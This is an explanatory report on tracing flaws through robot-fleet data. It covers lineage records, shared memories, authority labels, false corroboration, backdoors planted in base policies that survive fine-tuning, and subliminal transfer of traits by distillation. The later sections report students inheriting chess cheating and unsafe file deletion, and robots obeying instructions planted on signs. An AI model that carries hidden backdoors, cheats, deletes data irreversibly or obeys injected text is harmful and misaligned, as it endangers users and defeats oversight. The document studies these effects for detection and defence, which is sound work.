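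The example also shows why an auditor can't simply add up individual effects. Each robot seems to account for the whole collision, so the sum counts it twice. With the five robots that supplied 10 flawed episodes each, every individual effect was zero, so the sum was also zero despite the flaw.

This problem arises with influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing training examples without retraining. The effect of removing a group is usually estimated by adding up the estimates for its members. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that these sums correlated surprisingly well with the true effects on a range of real datasets, even when the errors were large. They also showed theoretically that this correlation need not hold in general.

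*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for every pair of examples to capture whether the two overlap or complement each other. In tests against actual retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, the largest of which used a small image network, the new estimates ranked groups by their effects considerably better than the plain sums did. Pairs may still be too small to reveal a group's effect. Removing any two of the five flawed robots changes nothing, so a correction based on pairs would also be zero if the auditor recorded only whether the flaw was present. A finer measure, such as how hard the robots grip, might fall a little with each removal and give the method a change to detect.

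Many current robot policies, including the one in the 96-robot fleet, learn a range of possible actions instead of a single average, so they are less likely to drive into the vase. They can still learn a false pattern from correct recordings. Suppose one site packs only heavy phones on black tables, gripping at 25 newtons, and another packs only glass phones on white tables, gripping at 10. A policy could learn to choose the force from the colour of the table. That rule fits every recording as well as the correct one does, but it would wrongly grip a glass phone on a black table at 25 newtons.

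*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) found this kind of problem in policies trained on large robot datasets. Such datasets often combine smaller collections that each vary little but differ greatly from one another. Features that happen to occur together in one collection then become shortcuts for the policy. In the phone example, the lack of a recording of a glass phone on a black table explains the flaw better than any recording in the pool.

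### What a complete lineage record would repair

A complete record would list every input and its source, every merge and training run that used it, and the policy version that produced each new episode. For the four robots with an average update of 2, this record is enough, because the auditor can look up the separate updates and see which robot sent the 8.

It also largely solves the problem of copied flaws. Starting from a hard grip in round 6, the auditor can look up the policy that produced it and the 30 episodes that trained that policy, then repeat the search for earlier rounds. The search ends at three hard grips that robot 17 recorded while running a policy that still gripped gently. That mismatch shows where the flaw entered. But the episodes themselves must be kept after they leave the rolling buffer, because a list of their names would not show which of the 30 contained a hard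 grip.

The five flawed robots share responsibility, so even perfect records would leave each with a 1/5 share and could not single one out. Chockler and Halpern distinguish shared responsibility from ignorance with the example of a firing squad. Ten marksmen fire, but only one has live bullets, and none of them knows who. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, while each has a degree of *blame* of 1/10, because blame depends on what they know. Similarly, an auditor who knows that one of four robots sent an 8, but has no log, can give each only a 1/4 chance of being the source. A log would change one of those chances to 1 and the rest to 0.

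Lineage can also give an auditor far too many records to check. In *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010) searched a film database for the genres of films by directors named Burton. They had in mind Tim Burton, who is known for dark fantasy, and were surprised to get "Music" and "Musical". The lineage of those two answers contained 137 records. When they ranked the records behind "Musical" by degree of responsibility, *Sweeney Todd*, a musical that Tim Burton did direct, tied with three different directors named Burton. The records were correct, but the search specified only a surname. A ranking of robot episodes could similarly lead an auditor to a labelling rule that ignores force. For some types of query, however, Meliou and colleagues proved that computing this ranking is NP-hard, so no known method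 is fast in every case.

When robots share responsibility for a flaw, the repair has to address the whole group. Removing the data from four of the five flawed robots would stop the flaw, but the 10 bad episodes left in the pool would be halfway to the threshold, so removing all 50 would be safer. To fix the policy that judges phones by the table, someone has to record glass phones on black tables and heavy phones on white ones, because there is no bad data to delete.

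## What happens to source labels when stored memories are merged or reused?

A complete lineage record starts with a label on every stored memory naming the robot that made it. Some robot systems omit this label, and merging can remove it in the others. Only a few teams have published shared memories for robots, so most measurements of what merging loses come from software agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks.

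### What a shared robot memory keeps

Suppose a pile of boxes half-blocks a warehouse aisle, and every robot that passes loses a little time steering around it. A few days later, an operator notices the delays but has no record of their cause. *Industrial ReMEmbR* (Yammine, Wahidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory that the robotics company Idealworks built with NVIDIA to answer questions such as what caused the delays.

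A computer on each robot turns a three-second camera clip into three compressed versions and uploads only those:

- a list of 768 numbers that summarises the clip and makes it searchable
- "vision tokens", from which a model on the server can answer questions about one frame
- a compressed five-frame video, from which the server can rebuild the pictures

The raw frames never leave the robot, but an auditor could still recover much of their content from the stored tokens. The team asked the model three questions about each of 150 images, and it gave the same answer from the tokens as from the original image in all 450 cases. An auditor can therefore ask new questions about an old memory. The rebuilt images were also close to the originals, differing mainly in fine textures and thin edges.

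That second test used still images repeated five times, so it does not show how well the system rebuilds movement. In the team's projections for a large fleet, each robot stores one three-second clip every 12 seconds, which leaves three quarters of its working time unrecorded. The clips also contain only camera footage, so they would include no readings from a drifting force sensor like robot 17's.

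Each clip has one row in a database. An appendix lists what the row contains: the searchable numbers, the position, the heading, the time, a verdict on whether there was traffic ahead and a reference to the larger files. The list does not include the robot's name. The search tools can find clips by description, position or time, but not by robot.

An auditor may still be able to link the memory to the robot. Operators can click on a robot to get a description of its latest memory, so the software has some way to match the two. The fleet's routing software also receives regular position reports from every robot. If the company keeps those reports, an auditor can look up which robot was in that aisle at that moment, though two robots passing close together could be hard to tell apart.

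Storage costs may push companies to keep less data. A fleet of 100 robots would add about 3.9 terabytes a month, and Yammine and colleagues suggest merging routine observations of the same place while keeping surprising ones in full. But a constant fault would look routine, so if one robot's dirty lens made the same aisle look blocked every day, the program might merge the clips that could have revealed the problem.

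### How a repeated choice becomes a rule

*A semantic autonomy framework for VLM-integrated indoor mobile robots* (Abaza, Staicu and Doicin, 2026) describes the Semantic Autonomy Stack, a system that turns repeated decisions into rules. It ran on two wheeled robots on one floor of a university in Bucharest. People give the robots sometimes vague instructions, and each robot chooses among 24 mapped locations. Simple rules handle requests that name a place or an object. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, handles the rest but needs several seconds for each decision.

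If the model keeps choosing the same location for the same instruction, the system can store that choice as a rule and stop asking the model. The instruction must meet three conditions:

- the logs contain at least three decisions about it
- at least 80% of those decisions chose the same location
- at least one accepted decision came from the vision-language model

The team tested three instructions four times each. For one about wet gloves, a robot chose the location by the radiator every time, so the choice became a rule. An instruction about a quiet corner led to the same location three times out of four, and one about deliveries only twice, so neither became a rule. The team then installed the wet-gloves rule on the second robot, which followed it four times without calling the model. This was the only rule they showed passing from one robot to the other under the final version of the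 software.

The program drops the source label when it merges decisions into a rule. It groups decisions by instruction, regardless of which robot made them. The finished rule contains the location, the number of decisions and one example of the instruction, so an auditor would see roughly "wet gloves, radiator, 4". The logs still link each decision to a robot, so an auditor can trace the sources for as long as someone keeps the logs. The public logs are not enough to do this for an older set of six rules. The team compiled those rules from a longer history than the 17 logs it released, so outsiders can read the rules but cannot rebuild them.

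Abaza and colleagues stress that their conditions measure whether a choice is stable, not whether it is right. With four decisions, all four have to agree, because three out of four is only 75%. The test can therefore favour a consistent mistake over a choice that is usually right. A model that misreads an instruction in the same way 95% of the time would pass with a probability of 0.95⁴, or about 81%, while one that picks the right location 75% of the time and varies otherwise would pass only about 32% of the time.

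Chance also affects the results. The researchers replayed the recorded images through three models, with three random seeds for each. The quiet-corner instruction, which had failed in the real run, passed in eight of the nine replays.

A correct rule can also cause a wrong action when the software applies it to the wrong request. To match a new instruction to a stored one, the software ignores common words, counts the words the two share and divides by the number of distinct words across the two. It accepts a match that scores at least 0.75, unless a rule for another location scores almost as high. Suppose the stored words are "dry", "wet" and "gloves", and someone asks a robot to dry wet gloves outside. Three of the four words match, so the robot would follow the stored rule and go to the radiator. The researchers wrote 15 instructions that resembled stored ones but meant something else,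 and nine of them triggered the stored rule. They designed these instructions to be difficult, so nine in 15 is not an everyday error rate. But the result shows that a rule can send a robot to the wrong place even if an auditor checks every decision behind the rule and finds them all correct.

The team also gave one robot 28 new instructions after locking the list of acceptable answers. The robot's outcome was acceptable for 17 of them. The fast rules made five of the 28 decisions without the model, and one of those five was wrong. When asked "Where is the H sign?", the robot drove to a location where an object detector had reported a stop sign. Five decisions are too few to estimate an error rate (the 95% interval is about 4% to 62%).

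This error came from a general rule for matching object names, not from a remembered choice. It was still hard to trace because the system had not saved the exact information behind the decision. The researchers had to infer the likely cause from their code and related records.

### A robot that inherits two memories

The wet-gloves experiment passed on a single rule. *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (Yan, Jia and Yang, 2026) tested what happens when a robot receives the entire memory of two others. The experiment used four simulated indoor scenes and 166 object-finding tasks. Robots A and B had each explored about half of the space, robot C had no memory, and robot D received the merged memory of A and B.

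Robot C found the object in 24.1% of tasks, and robots A and B in about 54–58%. Robot D succeeded in 77.1% of tasks when given a text description of the object and 82.5% when given a picture. The results for robots A and B also work as a leave-one-out test, since each shows roughly what robot D could do without the other's contribution. This test is easy to run while the team still has the separate memories and far harder once it has only the merged one.

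The researchers did not test robot D with false memories. Robot D has no history of its own to compare them with, so it might discover that an object's recorded location is wrong only by going there. Yan and colleagues recommend that each entry record what a robot saw, when, which robot saw it and how fresh the information is. They describe images, positions and detected objects in the experiment's memory, but do not mention labels identifying which robot saw what.

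### When an observation becomes an instruction

When a program merges stored memories, it can turn an observation, such as "Robot 17 gripped the phone at 25 newtons", into an instruction, such as "grip phones at 25 newtons". The instruction keeps the number but omits that it came from a single observation, which is a reason to be careful with it. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this *authority collapse* and measures it in software agents, but nobody has run the same test on robots.

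Their benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, starts from 50 customer-service conversations. The researchers wrote seven pairs of versions of each, for 350 pairs in all. Both versions in a pair contain the same claim, such as that the user lives in Seattle. In one, the user states it directly, so an agent may use it to update the user's profile. In the other, it comes from a source without that authority, such as a third-party report, and the user never confirms it. A language model then turns each version into a short list of memories.

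The team combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from widely used products, with seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one unconfirmed claim was stored as if the user had approved it. The other combination avoided this error only because it stored none of the unconfirmed claims. On average, the models left out 74.0% of these claims, stored 17.8% without the limits on their use and stored 8.2% with those limits. About two thirds of the stored claims therefore looked more authoritative than they were.

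When the researchers forced the models to keep the claim, 55.8% of the unconfirmed claims lost their qualifiers. When they also told the models to preserve the speaker and any uncertainty, the figure fell to 9.9%.

Each agent then received one of these memories and a task that depended on it. The same action was required if the user had stated the claim in the memory and forbidden if the claim was unconfirmed.

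| What the agent received | Forbidden actions taken | Permitted tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source in the wording | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim alone, with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| The claim with the lowest authority of any source in the conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |

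When the agents were given only the claim, they acted about equally often in both cases, because nothing in the memory distinguished them. Naming the source in the sentence helped only a little, but a separate label worked much better. This suggests that a fleet should store a memory's source in its own field rather than in a phrase like "according to robot 17".

The last row shows that agents can hardly use any of their memory under a cautious rule that gives each merged entry the lowest authority of everything near it. For example, a packing rule based on 96 robots would become suspect as soon as one of those robots did.

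In a test of the whole process, another language model assigned the labels. Forbidden actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, while completed tasks went from 139 to 140. But the memory had kept only 139 of the 350 unconfirmed claims, so most of the cases did not test the labels.

These results should apply best to fleets that use language models to merge written notes, and much less to fleets that average settings or policy weights. A fleet would also need its own rules about authority, because AuthMem-Bench gives the output of software tools the lowest level of authority, but sensor readings are a robot's main evidence. For example, a company might accept a robot's reading as proof of what happened but let only an engineer set a grip limit.

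Robots could also pick up instructions from their surroundings. Yammine and colleagues warn that their agent might take in text from a sign or screen in front of a camera and obey it. They are developing a protective layer but have not yet reported tests of it. If someone put up a sign telling robots to avoid an aisle, and a merging program dropped the words "a sign said" from the stored memory, the instruction would look like a company rule to later robots.

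### How ordinary software loses the labels

Source labels can disappear even when no model misjudges anything. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for software agents that IBM uses in its own products. After each task, a language model writes one to three short lessons. The system groups similar lessons and merges them into guidelines, each with a *support* count, the number of lessons it came from. In one test, 290 lessons became 191 guidelines, and 144 of those came from a single lesson.

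An early version of the merging program built each new guideline from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped all others, including the support count and a tag that another team relied on. The guidelines still read well. A robot fleet could lose its robot identifiers in the same way if an engineer added them to the traces but forgot to update the merging program.

IBM's team now checks that the support counts add up to the original number of lessons. This check catches lost and duplicated lessons but misses lessons credited to the wrong guideline, because the total stays the same. The counts also don't show which tasks a guideline came from, so that information needs a separate field.

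Such gaps are probably common. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more research on storing and retrieving information than on controlling or repairing it. It warns that merging can delete an exact identifier or date that someone later needs, even if the summary still does well in tests of overall recall.

### One source that looks like several

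The support count can mislead. Suppose a summary of robot 17's shift includes the line "phones need a firm grip", and a weekly report repeats it. Robot 60 reads the report, grips a phone hard, succeeds and writes its own note. The merging program finds three entries that agree and records a support of three, although the idea in all three came from robot 17. This is *false corroboration*, in which one source looks like several independent ones because its claim arrives by different routes.

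A short calculation shows how much it matters whether reports are independent. Suppose a robot is four times as likely to report that phones need a firm grip if they do than if they don't, and that both possibilities seem equally likely at first. One report raises the probability that they do to 4/5, or 80%. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and raise the probability to 64/65, or about 98.5%, but three copies of one report leave it at 80%. Robot 60's success adds almost no evidence, because a gentle grip would have succeeded too.

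A bug can have the same effect. In an early version of IBM's system, the program counted a lesson twice if the language model listed it twice in one merge. The check on the total now catches this, but it wouldn't catch robot 17's three entries, since each is a separate note.

Decisions made by a stored rule can even be counted as evidence for that rule. The published procedure for the Semantic Autonomy Stack counts every decision in the logs that an engineer selects, including those made by a stored rule, as long as the model made at least one of the decisions. The wet-gloves experiment produced five decisions by the model and four by the rule, all for the same location. If an engineer ran the procedure on all nine, the rule would appear to have nine supporting decisions, even though four of them only repeat it. Leaving out the rule's own decisions would correct the count.

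The same problem can affect tests of a memory. The full Semantic Autonomy Stack gave the expected answer to all five familiar instructions, compared with four when the researchers switched off the stored rules. But the expected answers were the locations in those rules, so an answer that followed a wrong rule would have counted as correct. Abaza and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had checked the expected answers independently.

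Asking a second system doesn't help check a stored entry if that system reads the same entry. In the warehouse memory, the traffic verdict was right for 660 of 914 simulated images. The agent that answers questions reads this verdict, and its answers agreed with it in 913 cases. An operator who looked up the verdict and then asked the agent would nearly always get two matching answers, even when both were wrong.

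A company might protect itself by ignoring any entry with only one source. That would stop an isolated mistake, but also discard useful experience. One of IBM's test agents completed 89.3% of its tasks with all 191 guidelines, compared with 85.7% when it used only the 47 that had a support of two or more. The filter would also let through robot 17's hard grip, because its support was falsely recorded as three.

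Storing the set of original sources is safer than storing a count. If all three entries carry the label {17}, merging them gives {17}, which is one source, whereas adding their counts gives three. This only works if robot 60's note records that the robot had read the weekly report, so software that captures lineage must log what each robot was using as well as what it did. Without that link, the set becomes {17, 60} and robot 60's note looks like independent confirmation.

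Even separate sources can share a mistake. One of IBM's guidelines was to keep requesting pages of results until a page came back with fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service returned only 5 items per page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and missed the rest. Many lessons supported the guideline, and all left out the same detail. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that support measures how often a lesson recurs, not whether it is correct. They fixed the guideline by hand.

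Robots of the same model can share mistakes in this way too. Yan and colleagues suggest that merging repeated sightings of an object can make its recorded location more reliable. That holds if the robots make different errors, but robots A and B used the same model to interpret what they saw. When *n* readings are equally precise and the errors of every pair have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as that of

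*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent readings. For 50 robots and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about two. To spot the problem, an auditor needs to know which sensor model, software version and labelling rule the robots had in common, as well as which robots contributed.

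## Does a flaw survive retraining and copying into new models?

Engineers cannot simply edit a flaw out of a policy's weights, so they usually hope that more training on good data will remove it. Sometimes that works, but some flaws survive. A flaw can also pass to a new model that was never trained on the corrupted traces.

### Further training on clean data

Companies usually make a robot policy by taking a *base model*, already trained on large datasets, and training it further on their own recordings. This further training is called *fine-tuning*. The 96-robot fleet, for example, started from the base model π₀.

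*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a behaviour deliberately planted in a base model would survive a customer's fine-tuning on clean recordings. The planted behaviour made the robot fail when a particular cue was present. After fine-tuning, the cue removed an average of 95.3% of the robot's normal success in one simulator, 91.7% in another and 79.8% on tabletop tasks with a real robot arm.

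Ordinary testing would have missed the problem. In one group of simulated tasks, the altered model succeeded 95.6% of the time without the cue, almost the same as a normal model's 96.9%. With the cue, it succeeded 2.0% of the time.

An auditor who has only the customer's recordings would find nothing wrong with any of them. Leave-one-out tests would not help either, because the flaw predates the customer's first episode. Tracing it requires records that go back to the base model, which another company may have trained. A useful clue would be the same flaw appearing in the robots of two companies that share a base model but no recordings.

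These scores are for a behaviour designed to last. An older kind of planted behaviour scored only 31.7% and 39.4% in the simulators and 36.6% on the real robot after the same treatment. Accidental flaws, such as robot 17's hard grip, are not designed to last and may fade as fast as the older kind or faster, but Zhou and colleagues did not test any.

The nearest evidence on whether a flaw fades with retraining comes from language models. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful answers to one narrow kind of request, such as medical advice, and the models began giving harmful answers to other requests too. Fine-tuning them again on good answers usually brought the harmful ones close to zero, even when the good answers came from a different kind of task. A robot's flawed grip may be harder to correct this way,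 because good answers on any subject counteract a general tendency to give harmful ones, whereas a shirt-folding episode contains nothing that would teach a robot not to squeeze a phone.

### Learning from another model's outputs

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A company might use it to transfer the abilities of a large cloud policy to a model that fits on each robot's small computer. A fleet that keeps learning does something similar, because its current policy chooses the actions in the episodes that train the next version.

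It seems natural that a student could learn only what the outputs show. In 2026, *Nature* published an experiment by Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues in which students learned more than that. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated it with openly available models and describe the steps:

1. Tell a language model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
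2. Discard any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining numbers, without mentioning cats.
4. Ask the copy for its favourite animal.

The copy often names the teacher's animal. This is *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to that trait. In a version of this experiment reported in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), students whose teachers favoured cats named a cat in 42% of their answers about an animal they love, compared with 8% for the original model.

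Training on numbers might by itself change a model's preferences, so researchers need a control. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) counts a trait as transferred only if the student shows it more than both the original model and a second student trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference.

Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the numbers among the teacher's replies, destroying their order. The effect shrank sharply, which suggested that the signal lay in the sequences. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found a different pattern in smaller models. They replaced every number with a random one, keeping only how often the teacher used each number first. In one family of models, 40–92% of the effect remained, and in another, 5–36%. Where frequencies carry the signal, an auditor could detect it by counting numbers across the whole dataset,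 but not by reading any single reply.

### Why unrelated data can carry a flaw

Cloud and colleagues proved that a small enough training step on a teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, moves a student with the same base towards the teacher, as Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*.

A toy policy shows how this could affect a grip. It has two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0:

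- grip on a phone = 10 + *a* newtons
- speed when folding a shirt = 20 + 0.1(*a* + *b*) cm per second

Suppose training on robot 17's traces raises the teacher's *a* to 15. The teacher now grips phones at 25 newtons and folds shirts at a harmless 21.5 cm per second. A student starts from the same base and learns only to copy the folding speed. Both weights affect that speed equally, so ordinary training raises each of them to 7.5. The student then matches the teacher's folding speed but also grips phones at 17.5 newtons, although it has never seen a phone.

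A second student might have a folding speed of 20 + 0.1(*b* − *a*). Before training, it behaves exactly like the first student. But training it to fold at 21.5 cm per second raises *b* to 7.5 and lowers *a* to −7.5, which reduces its grip to 2.5 newtons. The same shirt-folding episodes therefore pass on part of the hard grip to the first student but make the second likely to drop the phone.

The general argument is short if the student minimises squared error. Let *v* be the small change that the teacher's training made to the shared base weights, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how each weight affects each output in the distillation data. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jv*, and the student's first step is *ηJ*ᵀ*Jv*, where *η* is the step size. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

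*v* · (*ηJ*ᵀ*Jv*) = *η*|*Jv*|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever the teacher's outputs have changed at all. The argument holds only if both models have the same *J*, which is why the shared base matters.

The theorem covers one small step, while real training takes many. Researchers study the longer process in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. As *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes, the network has "ghost" outputs that nobody trains, in addition to its answers about digits. A student that sees only random noise and copies only the teacher's ghost outputs can still learn the teacher's skill with digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, found that the pull towards that skill stayed weak but positive throughout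 training and helped to cause the transfer. A method meant to prevent the transfer weakened the pull but did not stop the student from learning the skill.

Large language models may have a more specific mechanism. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that telling a model to love cats has much the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to its internal signals. The student learns a similar vector. Undoing the change along that vector removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. Different models represent cats differently, which would explain why the trait transfers poorly between them.

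### How much depends on a shared base

In the *Nature* study, the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, a model with a different base. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found the same pattern when they tested a skill. They trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained student models on its answers to unrelated questions. A student with the same base improved from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although it could reach 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

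In thousands of trials, Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and the typical gain in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
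| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of its finished replies, transfer was not consistently stronger between models with the same base. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) adds that transfer between models can occur when the training questions cover many subjects. Using a different base therefore lowers the risk of passing on a flaw but does not remove it.

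Even with a shared base, the effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. In one test, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the opening instruction matched the one from training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed it. The original model's rate was 8.9%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights. Their conclusion that it was an artefact of LoRA goes too far, because Tang and colleagues later produced it in a small model while training all the weights. But *Subliminal Steering* reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models with the usual instruction-based method, so it isn't safe to assume that every student inherits every trait.

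### From favourite animals to deleted files

According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that traits such as a favourite animal are simplistic. Dubiński and colleagues tested more complex ones. They made a teacher model cheat at computer chess, then trained student models on number sequences it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that had not been made to cheat.

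They also trained a teacher to answer in French only when a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, which were trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of those prompts and for none of the others. A robot flaw can be conditional in the same way, for example by affecting only glass phones.

Both results used the teacher's probabilities. With finished replies alone, the French rule needed 50 times as much data and reached 17.0% at best. This matters for robots because a trace normally records the action the policy chose, without the alternatives.

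Amjith and colleagues tested whether a trait learned from numbers would affect how student models represent images. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated pictures moved towards the teacher's favourite subject. However, the students often did not inherit the teacher's attitude to the subject. Students of teachers that hated cats named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of teachers that loved cats. An auditor may therefore need to check students for altered forms of a teacher's flaw.

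The experiment closest to robotics involved software agents. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts when it could have archived or suspended them. The teacher then carried out safe tasks, such as listing directories and writing reports. The researchers removed every record that mentioned deletion or anything like it, then used the remaining records to train a student model built on the same base model as the teacher.

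They tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of the increase came from the records' terse style, from which the student learned to act at once. A control student, whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions, chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials.

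In another test, the agents could investigate first and their actions took effect. The student destroyed something permanently in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the control and 6.4% for the original model. Rates varied widely between three training runs of the same student, which gave 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% in the first test. With a student from a different base model, the average rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of its three runs fell below the starting rate.

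### Would it happen in a robot fleet?

No published work appears to have tested subliminal learning in robot policies, but many fleets would meet the shared-base condition. Suppose the phone-packing company deletes every episode with a hard grip and retrains its original base model on the shirt-folding episodes that remain. If the flawed policy generated those episodes, the new policy is a student with the same base as its teacher. Two companies could also meet the condition by fine-tuning the same public base model and then exchanging recordings.

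Other features of a fleet could weaken the effect. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues report in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that mixing data from several teachers mostly suppresses it in language models. A pool usually contains episodes from many versions of a policy, but if all of them share the flaw, mixing them may do little to suppress the effect. Motors and objects also add variation to each movement, which could mask a faint signal. However, each chunk of actions in the 96-robot system contains 480 numbers, which leaves plenty of room for small differences that no operator would notice.

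A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could train one policy to grip phones hard and another to grip them gently, have both fold shirts, and train a fresh copy of the base model on each set of folding episodes. They could then measure how hard each copy grips a phone.

### Finding a flaw that no trace shows

With a complete lineage record, an auditor can usually trace a copied hard grip back to the episode that introduced it. If the flaw instead passed through shirt-folding episodes, the record points to thousands of traces, none involving a phone. Each would pass inspection, and removing any one would probably change very little.

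To test whether a more careful inspection would have helped, Dang and colleagues had a language model read all 1,200 records left after the keyword filter. It removed one, and the students' average rate of destructive choices did not fall. The visible actions in the flawed teacher's records were slightly milder than those in the control's. The keyword filter may itself have given the students information about the trait by removing more records for some tasks than for others, a pattern that appears only in the dataset as a whole. This cannot be the full explanation, because the trait also passed between larger models whose records the filter mostly kept.

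*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why single traces reveal so little. The researchers scored each number sequence by how much more likely it became when the model had the teacher's preference. This score barely predicted the effect of one training step on that sequence, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. They also sorted the sequences into ten groups and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. Many tiny effects added up over those steps, and a group's average score predicted its student's drift much better, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.85.

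In one form of distillation, the student generates its own answers and the teacher only scores them, so an inspector reading the training set would find no answers written by the teacher. Askin and colleagues found that harmful behaviour still transferred, and more strongly than when the student copied the teacher's answers.

An auditor who knows which model produced or scored the data can test that model as well. If the lineage record shows that policy version 212 recorded the folding episodes, an engineer can load version 212 and hand it a phone. If it squeezes too hard, the engineer can use the record to find the other policies that learned from it, which need the same test. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student in ambiguous situations. Their student models mostly obeyed when a task explicitly forbade deletion, so tests with clear prohibitions can miss the problem.

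The teacher's identity can also help when nobody knows what flaw to look for. Egan and colleagues take several datasets from the same teacher and fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each. Skills such as folding shirts or charging phones should change the weights by different amounts in different copies, while a trait that the teacher adds to everything should change them all in much the same way. The method looks for that consistent change:

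*û* = *S*⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖*S*⁻¹Δ̄‖

Here Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and *S* measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by *S*⁻¹ shrinks the changes that vary most. An engineer can push the weights in the resulting direction, *û*, to exaggerate the trait and see what it is. In language models, this method recovered animal preferences without any hint about what to look for. The method always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so the engineer has to check what the direction does. The method also requires records of which datasets came from the same teacher.

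Other methods examine the student or the data. Amjith and colleagues translated the changes in a student's weights into words and identified the trait of nearly every student. This may not work for robots, because there is no obvious word for a grip force. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the weight changes the data would cause correlate with the teacher's steering vector. This correlation could become a way to screen data before training.

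Testing the teacher also has limits, because it may not show how much of a flaw the teacher will pass on. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similarly strong preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference. A teacher with a mild flaw could therefore do more damage than one with an obvious flaw, so the auditor may need both a working copy of the teacher and its training data.

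## What records would preserve lineage, and what do they cost?

An engineer can test an old policy only if someone kept a copy, and can search its training data only if someone recorded which data was used. In the artificial culture project at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, researchers kept a complete record on a small scale by logging every movement their robots copied from one another.

### A family tree of copied movements

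Winfield and Erbas's *On Embodied Memetic Evolution and the Emergence of Behavioural Traditions in Robots* describes copying among e-pucks, small wheeled robots with one low-resolution camera each. One robot drove a pattern, such as a triangle, while another watched. The second robot estimated the path from the size and position of the first robot's coloured skirt in its camera images, and converted it into turns and straight lines. Other robots could then copy the second robot's version when it drove it. The robots could not send each other their stored patterns, so they had to copy by watching, which introduced errors.

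Robohub's *Evolving robot swarm behaviour suggests forgetting may be important to cultural evolution* (2015) includes the family tree from a run with four robots. The run started with a triangle and a square, and each robot remembered only the last five patterns it had learned. At the end, the robots held 20 patterns between them, including 11 close relatives descended from the triangle through seven to nine rounds of copying. The tree also includes ancestors that the robots had deleted, so the log must have been separate from the robots' memories.

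The laboratory's log was detailed. A motion-tracking system recorded each robot's position, and the robots reported their internal states over Wi-Fi. Even so, Winfield and Erbas had to work through the logs step by step to match each stored pattern to the one it came from. That is feasible for a few dozen patterns, but a fleet that records thousands of episodes a day would need software to save these links when they form.

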